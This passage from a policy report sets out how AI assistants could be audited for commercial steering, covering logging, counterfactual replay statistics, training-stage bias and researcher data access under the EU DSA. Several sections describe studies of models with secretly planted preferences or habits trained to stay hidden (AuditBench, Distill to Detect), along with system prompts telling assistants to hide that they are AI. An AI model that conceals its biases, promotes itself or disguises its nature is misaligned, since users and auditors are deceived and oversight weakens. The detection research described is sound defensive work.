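Many decisions that affect answers happen outside any conversation. The log that Ojewale and colleagues propose would also cover changes to the service, such as a new prompt template or ranking setting, and would record who approved each one and why. An auditor could then see, for example, that the ranking formula changed on 3 June and who signed off. Companies may not have these records yet. According to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), code in machine-learning projects contains the most logging statements for training and the fewest for deployment, the stage where bids, tools and system prompts are used.

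Old system prompts are easy to store and read. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. Roughly 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users. These included orders to hide that the user was talking to an AI, so the 40% is not a rate of commercial steering. But reviewers can evidently review prompts line by line, and the team wants independent auditors to check them for conflicts of interest, among other things, before a product launches.

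For training, the company should record where its data came from, who or what judged the sample answers, and whether any score included clicks, bookings or revenue. For launches, it should record every measure the decision-makers saw. Suppose that in 20 launch decisions users rated the two candidate versions equally, and in 18 of them the company chose the version that earned more. If revenue had played no part, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 5,000. The company could still defend revenue as a fair tiebreaker, but it could no longer deny that revenue influenced its decisions.

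The payment register is the least developed part. Ojewale and colleagues propose a core format with fields for the model, dataset and deployment, but none for money. A register would list each company that pays the operator or receives money from it, the amount or rate, the dates, what the contract promises, and which parts of the system can read this information. It should include commissions, licensing deals with publishers, and payments in kind such as access to a shop's catalogue. It also needs entries for the operator's own products, although nobody pays to promote them, so that auditors know which brands to test for self-preferencing.

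The register becomes useful when an auditor can match it with the other records. If the cottages agreed to a 5% commission on 1 June, the ranking formula changed on 3 June, and their average rank rose from ninth to second that week, the auditor has a good reason to investigate. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. For example, the cottages might have risen in the ranking because they were renovated in May.

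### Replaying answers without the commercial inputs

Counterfactual replay is the way to test for a cause. The auditor runs the same prompts with and without commercial inputs and compares the answers. Qiu and Mei call for comparisons with a baseline that has no intervention, and TourMart, the test of a simulated travel agent, compares pairs of sales messages. Neither sets out a procedure for a whole assistant, so much of the following is inference:

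1. Draw a random sample of real prompts from the log, along with the conversation before each one.
2. Restore the model, system prompt, memories and pool of candidate web pages from the day of the answer.
3. Run this restored version twice without changing anything, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
4. Build a neutral version in which every company has the same bid, commission and partner status.
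5. Run both versions over the same period, starting before the earliest step that money could affect.
6. Score the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and compare them pair by pair.

The auditor needs to restore the larger pool from which the system chose, because a bid may already have decided which pages reached the final list of search results. Equal values are safer than blanks in the neutral version, since software may behave oddly when a field it expects is empty. The auditor should also leave prices, photographs and reviews unchanged. If the cottages' owner supplied better photographs along with the money, removing both would make it impossible to say which had helped.

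In an invented example, an auditor samples 10,000 prompts and counts the answers that name one brand. The neutral version of the assistant names it in 2,000 answers, and the version with commercial inputs names it in 2,400.

| | Named in neutral version | Not named in neutral version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named with commercial inputs** | 1,700 | 700 | 2,400 |
| **Not named with commercial inputs** | 300 | 7,300 | 7,600 |
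| **Total** | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The effect is 24% minus 20%, or four percentage points. To find out whether chance could explain it, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 9,000 prompts where both versions agree and looks only at the 1,000 where they differ. If the commercial inputs made no difference, each of these would be as likely to gain the brand as to lose it, like a coin toss. A thousand tosses usually give between 469 and 531 heads. Here 700 answers gained the brand and 300 lost it, so

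χ² = (700 − 300)² / (700 + 300) = 160

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level, and chance would essentially never produce 160. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 3.4 to 4.6 points. Without pairing the answers, two separate samples of prompts would need to be about three and a half times as large to give an equally precise estimate.

When too few answers change, the test can't reach significance. In one of TourMart's comparisons, Liu found only five pairs that differed, all in the same direction. By chance alone, five pairs would all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so even the most lopsided result possible wasn't significant at the 5% level.

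### Measuring chance variation first

The example doesn't show that payment changed 700 answers, because assistants' answers vary even when nobody changes anything. In the study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the products in repeated ChatGPT answers to one question had an average overlap of only 0.178, where 1 would mean identical lists. Turning down the randomness doesn't fully solve this. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that rounding and the way the hardware groups requests can make answers differ even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely word.

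Suppose that when the auditor runs the neutral version twice, 330 answers gain the brand and 320 lose it, a net change of ten from random variation. Roughly 300 of the 700 gains would then have happened anyway, and the auditor usually can't tell which ones. The auditor can be confident in the net effect of 400 answers, but can't point to one traveller's answer and say that money changed it.

The repeated run also helps detect faults in the test setup. If 500 answers mentioned the brand only in the second of two supposedly identical runs, and 150 only in the first, something other than payment must have changed, perhaps a web page that the restored version was still fetching live. McNemar's test would give a highly significant result for that fault too, so an auditor who had skipped the repeated run might report it as steering.

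Churn, the number of answers that change by chance, also determines how small an effect the audit can detect. With 10,000 prompts and 650 answers changing by chance, the audit would detect an effect of about 0.7 percentage points four times out of five. If four times as many answers changed by chance, the smallest effect it could detect at that rate would be about 1.4 points.

Both versions of the assistant must receive exactly the same wording. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) found that the brands in two answers overlapped by 50% to 61% when they repeated a prompt, but by only 14% to 29% when they rephrased it. The researchers work for a company with an interest in how brands appear in AI answers, but the gap is too large to ignore. An audit therefore needs many natural phrasings. It must also group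 phrasings of the same request, because counting them as independent prompts would make the result look more certain than it is.

Results do stabilize in large samples. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) asked AI systems the same 250 questions in February and September, and brands' overall shares of the recommendations in the two months had a correlation of 0.994. The most recommended brand still changed for about 11% of the questions.

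An average can also hide where steering happens. If all 400 extra mentions came from 1,000 prompts about hotels, the effect on those prompts would be 40 percentage points. The auditor should use the payment register to choose which categories to examine in advance, since anyone who divides the results in enough ways will find a large effect somewhere by chance.

If an assistant is built the way OpenAI describes ChatGPT, no bids or commissions reach the system that writes answers, so the auditor may find none to equalise. The two versions would then be identical, and comparing them would prove nothing. It would be better to compare the replay with the answers users originally received. If the original answers named the brand 2,400 times and the replay named it only 2,000 times, with everything in the log restored, then something missing from the log raised the original count.

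### Framing and omission

A test that counts mentions won't catch an assistant that names every hotel but praises only one. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to recommend brands in each of 42 categories and then to pick one. When a model was asked simply to name a brand, the one it named appeared in its recommendations 83% of the time but was its pick only 31% of the time. Nobody paid for this, but a payment could similarly make an assistant pick a rival less often while still listing it, and a test that counted mentions would detect almost nothing.

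The auditor therefore also needs graded comparisons. A reader sees the two answers side by side, without knowing which is which, and rates how much better one of them makes the cottages look, say from −2 to +2. The auditor could draw further questions from Camargo's account of commercial steering, such as which words describe each product, whose drawbacks the answer mentions, and whether the answers keep favoring the same company when the question changes. Ai and colleagues asked people to compare answers on questions such as which version seemed less manipulative and which better preserved the usefulness of the non-advertising content. An audit could adapt these questions, although the team wrote them for answers with visible ads.

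If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, about 800 pairs are enough to detect a small average shift in framing, of 0.1, four times out of five. Getting reliable ratings is harder than collecting enough pairs. Language models acting as judges disagreed widely in the sponsored flight experiments, so an auditor should also have people rate part of the sample.

An auditor can measure omission more easily from a log than by reading the answers. Qiu and Mei point out that most existing quality measures can't detect omission because they check only what an answer includes. The auditor can use the logged list of retrieved hotels to check how often each suitable one reached the final answer. If a cheaper rival appears in 60% of the neutral answers and 45% of those produced with commercial inputs, those inputs are making the assistant omit it more often, even if every sentence in every answer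 is true.

### Influence left over from training

Replay cannot detect a preference trained into the model, because the same model writes both sets of answers. If training has raised a hotel chain's share of recommendations from 20% to 30%, the share is 30% in both sets, so the measured effect is zero.

Searching the training data for the chain's name can miss the cause. Parikh studied three models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The largest shift in brand preferences usually came during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The models' preference for the brands that assistants tend to pick rose by between 11 and 24 percentage points. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 of these pairs for one model, looking for requests for advice in the relevant categories, only three of the answers marked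 as better named such a brand first.

Parikh suspects that the preferences came from the models that judged the answers. Only one model had a single judge, GPT-4o. Training moved that model's picks about eight points towards GPT-4o's favourites, though this estimate is quite uncertain. No sponsor was involved, but a developer could presumably pass on a commercial preference by using a judge that had it. Training records should therefore include the judge's identity and instructions.

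The ratings attached to training examples matter more than the number of examples about a company. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) examined a model that favoured one retailer when rating how well ads matched searches. Removing half of that retailer's training examples at random made no meaningful difference, but removing half of those with good or fair ratings reduced the preference. An inventory that listed only the number of examples per company would not show this effect.

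An auditor could also test the judge by giving it two answers that are identical except for the brand name. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) uses a similar swap on product descriptions, replacing real names with invented ones to separate a model's preference for a name from the merits of the product. Using the swap on a judge is an inference from that work, but the test would be easy to run, and a consistent preference for its maker's brand would be strong evidence of bias.

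Auditors can detect steering more reliably by comparing two versions of a model than by examining one. In *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026), researchers secretly gave a small Llama model a preference for the soft drink Fanta, using training text that had nothing to do with drinks. An automated auditor that questioned the model found the preference in 33% of its attempts. The researchers then trained a small add-on to make the original model imitate the altered one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it learned mainly the strongest one and exaggerated it. When the auditor questioned the original model with the add-on, it found the preference every time.

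That result comes from a model with three billion parameters, and larger add-ons worked much less well, so it may not hold for a system the size of ChatGPT. Other methods support the same conclusion, though. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the word probabilities of two versions of a model and could identify what the extra training was for, even when the developer had mixed the relevant examples with ordinary ones. Such comparisons would require developers to keep a copy of the model from each stage of training.

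The choice of prompts still matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the answers of two versions and found undocumented differences between a preview and a final release of Google's Gemini. On another model, the same kind of comparison missed a planted assumption that the user was a woman, which rarely surfaced in the 1,000 prompts. A preference for one hotel chain would be just as easy to miss with a general sample of prompts, so an auditor should use the payment register to decide what to ask about.

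If auditors have no clean earlier version of a model, they can compare it with other companies' models. Parikh found that when asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. These comparisons can reveal an unusual preference but not its cause, and they will miss any bias that the whole industry shares.

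Searching a single model for an unknown preference is much less reliable. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted habits, such as flattery or self-promotion, and trained them not to disclose these habits. An automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified the habit 35.5% of the time, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped with models trained in some ways but not others. A search of this kind that finds nothing is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model has no hidden preference.

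Internal tests may do better when the auditor already knows what to look for. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) altered a model's internal representation of gender while it assessed loan applicants and others, then measured how much its decisions changed. They often found that the decisions depended substantially on gender where changing words in the application had suggested little or no dependence. The same approach might work for a brand or the idea of a sponsor, but they didn't test that.

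### Matching records to the four tiers

Qiu and Mei suggest a type of test for each of their four tiers of influence: product matching, baseline comparison, action tracing, and long-term study. The records in the table are inferences about what those tests would need.

| Tier | Records | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Product mention | System prompt, ranks before and after adjustment, bids, payment register | Replay, counting mentions and top picks |
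| Framing | The same, plus training data, judges and reward scores | Replay with graded comparisons; comparison of model versions |
| Behavioural redirection | Tools called and passed over, links and follow-up questions offered, commissions | Replay from before the choice of tool, counting where users end up |
| Preference shaping | Saved memories, each user's past recommendations, launch measures | Comparison of randomly chosen groups of users over months |

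Detecting preference shaping requires an experiment that begins before anyone suspects a problem. An operator could keep a small random group of users on the neutral version for six months, then compare the percentage of these users and of other users who ask for a particular hotel chain by name. If 10% of the neutral group do so, about 14,700 users in each group would be enough to detect a rate of 11% among the others. That is a tiny number for a service with more than a billion weekly users, and the neutral group would receive worse advice only if commercial inputs improve the answers.

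### Altered and missing records

All of this evidence comes from the company under investigation. Ojewale and colleagues propose linking log entries in a hash chain to make later changes visible. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so if someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service.

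A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. Researchers have developed several ways to check that the recorded model really produced the recorded answer. *DiFR* (2025) replays an answer using the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, which leaves the operator almost no room to substitute something else. The checker needs a trusted copy of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims at closed models, with proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary computer and that reveal nothing about the model's weights. It lists a switched system prompt among the substitutions customers currently can't see. Such proofs would show that the operator used its registered prompt, but not whether that prompt contained instructions to favour a sponsor.

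Missing entries are harder to find. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the operator sends the user a cryptographic commitment with each answer so that it can't change its internal record later. If this were extended to the whole log, auditors could test for completeness by collecting these commitments as receipts from test accounts and volunteers and checking that each one matches an entry. If the operator had left out 1% of answers at random, 300 receipts would expose at least one gap 95% of the time. An operator that left out only suspicious answers might go undetected, so receipts from real shoppers would be more useful than those from test accounts.

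The operator also should not know in advance which answers an auditor will examine. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking models that run on many people's computers, chooses its sample only after the participants have committed to their records. An assistant's auditor could do the same by drawing the 10,000 prompts after the company has submitted that month's hash.

The payment register is easier to check than the other records because payments are also recorded elsewhere. Its total should match the revenue in the company's accounts, and a sample of advertisers can confirm what they bought. Neither check would reveal a favour that involved no money, such as better placement in return for access to a catalogue.

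### Storage and retention

Storage costs depend mainly on how much detail the log contains. *IMMACULATE* estimates that recording the scores behind each choice takes only about 1 kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. A 500-token answer would then take 500 kilobytes, and a billion such answers a day would take 500 terabytes, which is a lot to keep for a year. A short record of versions, identifiers, ranks and bids might take 10 kilobytes per answer, or 10 terabytes a day.

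A sensible compromise would be to keep the short record for every answer and the full record, including the pool of candidate pages, for a random sample. Sampling one answer in 10,000 would still give 100,000 full records a day, ten times as many as in the worked example. Old models take up little space by comparison. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about two terabytes. The company would also have to keep old models in working order, because replaying a past answer requires the model that produced it.

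*IMMACULATE* would let the operator delete its records after a set period unless the user asks for an audit. This suits a customer who suspects that a supplier has delivered a cheaper model, but it works poorly for commercial steering because most people in the bookshop experiment never noticed the steering and so would not have asked for an audit.

The DSA's yearly audits suggest a minimum period for keeping records. An auditor who examines a full year and reports some months later needs records from the first day of that year. About two years would therefore be reasonable for the short records, the payment register and the changes to the service, though this figure is an inference and not an existing rule. The sampled conversations are more sensitive because people tell assistants about their debts and illnesses, so the company could delete them once the audit and any dispute over it have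 ended. The log should also record each deletion so that an auditor can distinguish an expired record from a missing one.

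## Who should see the records: researcher access and its limits

An operator could keep all these records for two years without showing them to anyone outside the company. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal way to obtain data from very large services, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect it to apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Article 40 has worked poorly so far. Nearly eleven months after researchers could first apply for non-public data under the full procedure, regulators had not approved any applications.

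### Two ways to ask for data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. Researchers outside universities, such as those at non-profit groups, can qualify.

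Under Article 40(4), a regulator decides which researchers get access to non-public data. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. The coordinator vets the researchers and then requires the company to provide the data. Applicants must meet the conditions above, belong to a research organisation, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

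Most of the largest services have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision on most applications. Researchers elsewhere can apply through their own country's coordinator, whose assessment is only advisory. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán encourages EU researchers to take this route because it expects so many applications.

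Requiring commercial independence excludes some of the people who know most about ChatGPT's ads. SE Ranking, for example, would probably not qualify because it sells ad-tracking software. American academics could apply, since researchers don't have to be based in the EU.

### From application to data

The European Commission set out the detailed procedure in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a supplementary law that fills in the technical parts of the DSA. It took effect on 29 October 2025.

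Suppose a university team wants ChatGPT's records on hotel recommendations. The team applies through an EU web portal, and the Irish coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If the coordinator approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" stating which data to provide, by what date and under what conditions. It also publishes a summary.

OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that providing it would create significant vulnerabilities, for example by exposing trade secrets. The coordinator has another 15 days to respond. If OpenAI still disagrees, it can request mediation at its own expense, which can take up to 65 working days, including the time to appoint a mediator. The coordinator can refuse to take part and isn't bound by the outcome.

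If every stage took the maximum time, the coordinator's request would take nearly eight months to become final, or longer if the coordinator extended its 80-day deadline. A team that applied in January could still be waiting in September, by which time OpenAI might have replaced the model.

For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers analyse the data without taking a copy away. Whoever runs it must log their access and give them enough computing power for the project. The company may not restrict which analytical software the researchers use.

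The delegated act gives examples of data researchers can request. Those relevant to commercial steering include data used to personalise recommendations, data on ad targeting, the prices advertisers pay per click, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users.

A/B tests could be especially useful because random assignment separates the effect of a change from everything else happening at the same time. If OpenAI had tried a ranking bonus for publishing partners on a random 1% of users, the results would show how much the bonus changed those users' answers, without anyone having to replay anything. But researchers can obtain results only from tests that the company chose to run and kept records of.

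### The first year of applications

Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025) report in *Regulating pressing systemic risks* that they asked all 27 national coordinators for data on how platforms moderate illegal content. They sent the requests between March and June 2024, before the delegated act existed, and obtained no meaningful data. One authority replied that it couldn't accept a request in a foreign language.

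Language also caused trouble under the new procedure. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their Dutch research team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team wanted TikTok's data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including hidden influencer marketing. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026.

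The application failed five of the seven conditions. The team's members worked full time at universities, but they had not proved that they were qualified researchers because their documents were not in a language the Irish authority accepts. The application also fell short on commercial independence, data security, the reasons for requesting this data over this period, and the plan for publishing results without exposing personal data.

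Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They treated the application like a bid for research funding, when it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible but favours large universities. Several of the faults also concerned paperwork more than the value of the research.

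Coordinators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Advertising transparency and AI features were among the main subjects. In June, the law firm Matheson was still waiting for Ireland's first reasoned request (*Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk on 16 September that coordinators went through several rounds of questions with applicants and had not yet approved anyone, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

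Access is difficult partly because researchers must specify the data they want without knowing what a company has. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, identifies this as a particular problem with Article 40(4). Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones highly superficial. A team studying ChatGPT might ask for "the ranking score of each web page" and learn months later that OpenAI stores something different under another name.

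The law doesn't define "data" either. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised numbers. An operator that counted only numbers as data might provide monthly totals of brand mentions but withhold system prompts and the minutes of a launch meeting.

### Disputes over public data

Access to public data has also been contentious, although it involves fewer secrets. The Commission has fined X partly for obstructing that access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* concludes from the decision that platforms can't use high prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of where they work, or ban scraping in their terms.

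AliExpress avoided a similar decision by making binding commitments in June 2025. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access. On 30 November 2026, it accepted binding commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and handling complaints. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers, so the part of Meta's case about researcher access apparently remains open.

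Researchers might do better in court, but the case law has not clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA themselves (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bits of Freedom did so successfully against Meta in Amsterdam, but that case concerned feed settings, not access to data. Matheson points out that a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to challenge the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law, so even an approved application could end up in court.

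### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

The nearest precedent for an assistant is a request for data about Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit research group, filed the request in the first week of the new procedure. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the generated summary. The group fears that newspapers and other reliable sources will lose the visitors they depend on.

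Only Google can see what its users do after every search, so this request is a good use of Article 40(4). It is also modest because Google could meet it with totals, without anyone reading a user's searches.

Even so, the totals could mislead. Suppose people click on a website after 8% of searches with an AI Overview and after 15% of searches without one. The gap could arise because Google shows Overviews mostly for simple questions, such as a film's running time, where people would rarely click on a website anyway. Researchers would need results from a test in which Google switched Overviews off for a random group of users to measure their effect. The same problem arises with ads in ChatGPT, since OpenAI shows them mostly in conversations about shopping.

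AlgorithmWatch also couldn't explain why Overviews on German politics became less common after September 2025. That month it had found them easily, although Google had said it would not show Overviews on political topics. Some named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. Google may have reacted to a complaint from AlgorithmWatch and its allies, or changed the system for another reason. Researchers could probably find out in minutes from a dated record of changes.

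Google assessed the risks of AI Overviews before launching it in the EU and sent the assessment to the European Commission, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. AlgorithmWatch complained that the details remained unknown.

The group sent its request to the German coordinator, but Ireland makes the final decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this research. They probably meant the application, because AlgorithmWatch describes only a request and Weller said two weeks later that no application had succeeded. The request was the group's second attempt. It had asked for data about chatbots on 17 February 2024, when the rules were first due to apply, and then waited 20 months for a working procedure.

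### What changes when conversations are private

Researchers can learn a lot from public posts on X or TikTok, but very little of what happens in ChatGPT is public. They could collect custom chatbots, conversations that users have chosen to publish, and eventually the ad repository. Published conversations are a poor sample because people rarely share ordinary requests, such as asking for a cheap hotel.

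Researchers might still be able to use Article 40(12) by arguing that ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible, since anyone can ask it a question. If a regulator agreed, OpenAI might have to let them send thousands of automated test questions. OpenAI could reply that, unlike a post on X, an answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. No court or regulator appears to have decided this.

Non-public data is also more sensitive for an assistant than for most platforms, because the details that explain an answer may also expose the user. Suppose ChatGPT recommends the cottages in Santa Fe over a cheaper hotel because the hotel has stairs and the user mentioned three weeks earlier that she uses a wheelchair. If the company removes that memory from the log to protect her, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the recommendation was paid for. If the company leaves it in, the researcher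 learns about her disability, and perhaps enough else to identify her.

The usual method of anonymising search data, which is to release only searches that many people have typed, would work poorly for conversations with AI assistants. Many people type "hotels Santa Fe", but almost no two long conversations are the same, so a rule based on frequency would remove nearly everything worth studying. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must share data on searches and clicks with competing search engines, and the European Commission has moved to limits based on the length of a search and the entities it names. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* describes this change as a real improvement that still leaves some weaknesses.

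### Four levels of access

Nobody needs full access to the records to test for commercial steering. The table compares four levels of access, from the widest audience to the narrowest. The third level is a proposal, because no rule yet gives auditors a clear right to replay an assistant's answers.

| Who has access | What they can see | What they can find out | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
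| The public | Ad repository and published statistics | Who advertises, on which topics, and how often | Whether a payment changed an answer |
| Vetted researchers in a secure environment | Sampled logs and the company's A/B tests | Whether a hotel rose in the ranking after it began paying; what the company's own tests found | The answer without the payment, unless the company tested it |
| Auditors with replay rights | Logs, payment register and working copies of past models | How much commercial inputs changed the answers | Favours missing from the register, and what managers intended |
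| Regulators | Contracts, internal messages and accounts | Who agreed to the payment and whether the company hid it | The size of the effect, unless they order a replay |

Researchers may not be able to replay answers even if a coordinator approves their application. Article 40 gives them access to data, but OpenAI doesn't have the answer ChatGPT would have given without a payment. A company can ask for changes to a request because the data doesn't exist, and it could do the same for a page's rank before a commercial adjustment if it never stored that rank. The right of access is therefore of little use without a duty to keep records.

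Secure environments also make it harder for others to check the results. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that researchers may have to sign contracts forbidding them to share the data with anyone outside the team. A team studying OpenAI's logs could make errors like those that Maier and colleagues first made in their flight test, and nobody outside the team could spot them. Coordinators could reduce this risk by letting a second team repeat the analysis in the same environment.

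Regulators have the strongest powers, but what they learn doesn't automatically reach the public. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the Commission consider releasing a report by X on its compliance with the DSA. The Commission did not follow the recommendation, arguing that such risk assessments are presumed confidential. The Ombudsman disagreed.

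It would be reasonable to give auditors and regulators the payment register and full replay rights, give researchers the sampled logs and test results, and publish the size of any effect an audit finds. If people learned that commercial inputs had raised one hotel brand's mentions from 20% to 24%, they could judge the promise of answer independence without seeing any conversations.

### Privacy and trade secrets

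Privacy is the most serious objection to giving researchers access to the logs. Users did not agree to have academics read their conversations, and a leak could do more harm than a slightly biased hotel recommendation.

The risk depends on who reads which records, though, and much of the work needs no human reader. Software can run a replay inside the company's own systems and report only how often each brand appeared. People must read some answers to judge framing, but those answers could come from users who agreed to take part. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the auditor should check that the brand counts from their conversations resemble those from the random sample.

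EU law already allows some of this access. The delegated act treats Article 40(4) as a legal obligation that permits a company to process personal data to answer a reasoned request. Researchers must explain their own legal basis, and the coordinator can consult the data protection authorities. These safeguards seem adequate for sharing a limited sample in a secure environment, but they would not justify publishing conversations, even with the names removed.

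Companies also object that their ranking methods are trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from the formula that selects ChatGPT's sources, and a researcher with access to it might later work for Google. The contracts raise a similar concern, since a hotel chain may not want its rivals to know it pays a 5% commission.

According to the European Commission, commercial considerations can change how a company provides data but do not automatically justify refusing it. When a company claims that access would make it vulnerable, the coordinator must consider how likely and severe the harm is, and how far the conditions of access already prevent it. A secure environment addresses most of the concern about formulas. For the contracts, an auditor can check whether payments affected answers and publish the result without disclosing the commission paid.

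Weller noted that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling data to customers. The data they sell may be less sensitive than the data researchers want, but a company should have to explain the difference for each data field. A claim of secrecy is especially weak for a payment the law requires the company to disclose.

### Marketers and smaller providers

Publishing the records could also help marketers manipulate answers. If a research paper showed that hotel websites with a table of prices rise five places in ChatGPT's source ranking, thousands of hotels would add one. Users would then get answers shaped by marketing skill, which may be no better than answers shaped by payment.

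Article 40 requires vetted researchers to publish their results, which makes it harder to keep findings from marketers who could use them to influence assistants. But marketers already influence assistants without any access to the logs, for example through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Publishing an average effect of payment would add little harm, since a hotel can't use that figure to rewrite its website. Scores for individual pages would be much more useful to marketers, so researchers should keep those inside the secure environment. If a detailed finding needs to be published, delaying it by several months would make it less useful to marketers, but would also delay the warning to users.

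For smaller providers, the cost depends on which duties apply. Small assistants such as Duck.ai are exempt from Article 40. If a new law required all assistants to keep records, storage would be cheap. At 10 kilobytes per answer, an assistant with 600,000 users who each ask 20 questions a month would produce 120 gigabytes of short records a month, or just under three terabytes over two years, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

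Replay would be much more expensive for small providers. Many rent their models from larger companies, so they can't restore last year's version themselves. A fairer rule would require a small provider to keep the short records and a payment register, and would let a regulator order a replay only when it has grounds for suspicion. A provider that takes no ads, commissions or other commercial benefits would have little to enter in the register, apart from any products of its own.

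### The US agreement on outside auditors

Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported the White House's announcement on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Microsoft, which shows ads in Copilot, is not on the list.

These audits will probably not cover commercial influence. The announced commitments concern safety teams and internal controls, and an auditor could approve a company's controls against dangerous uses of its models without checking how those models rank hotels. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the government could still add commercial influence to them. An auditor who already had access to a company's models and system prompts could test for commercial steering at relatively little extra cost, provided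 the company also supplied its payment records.
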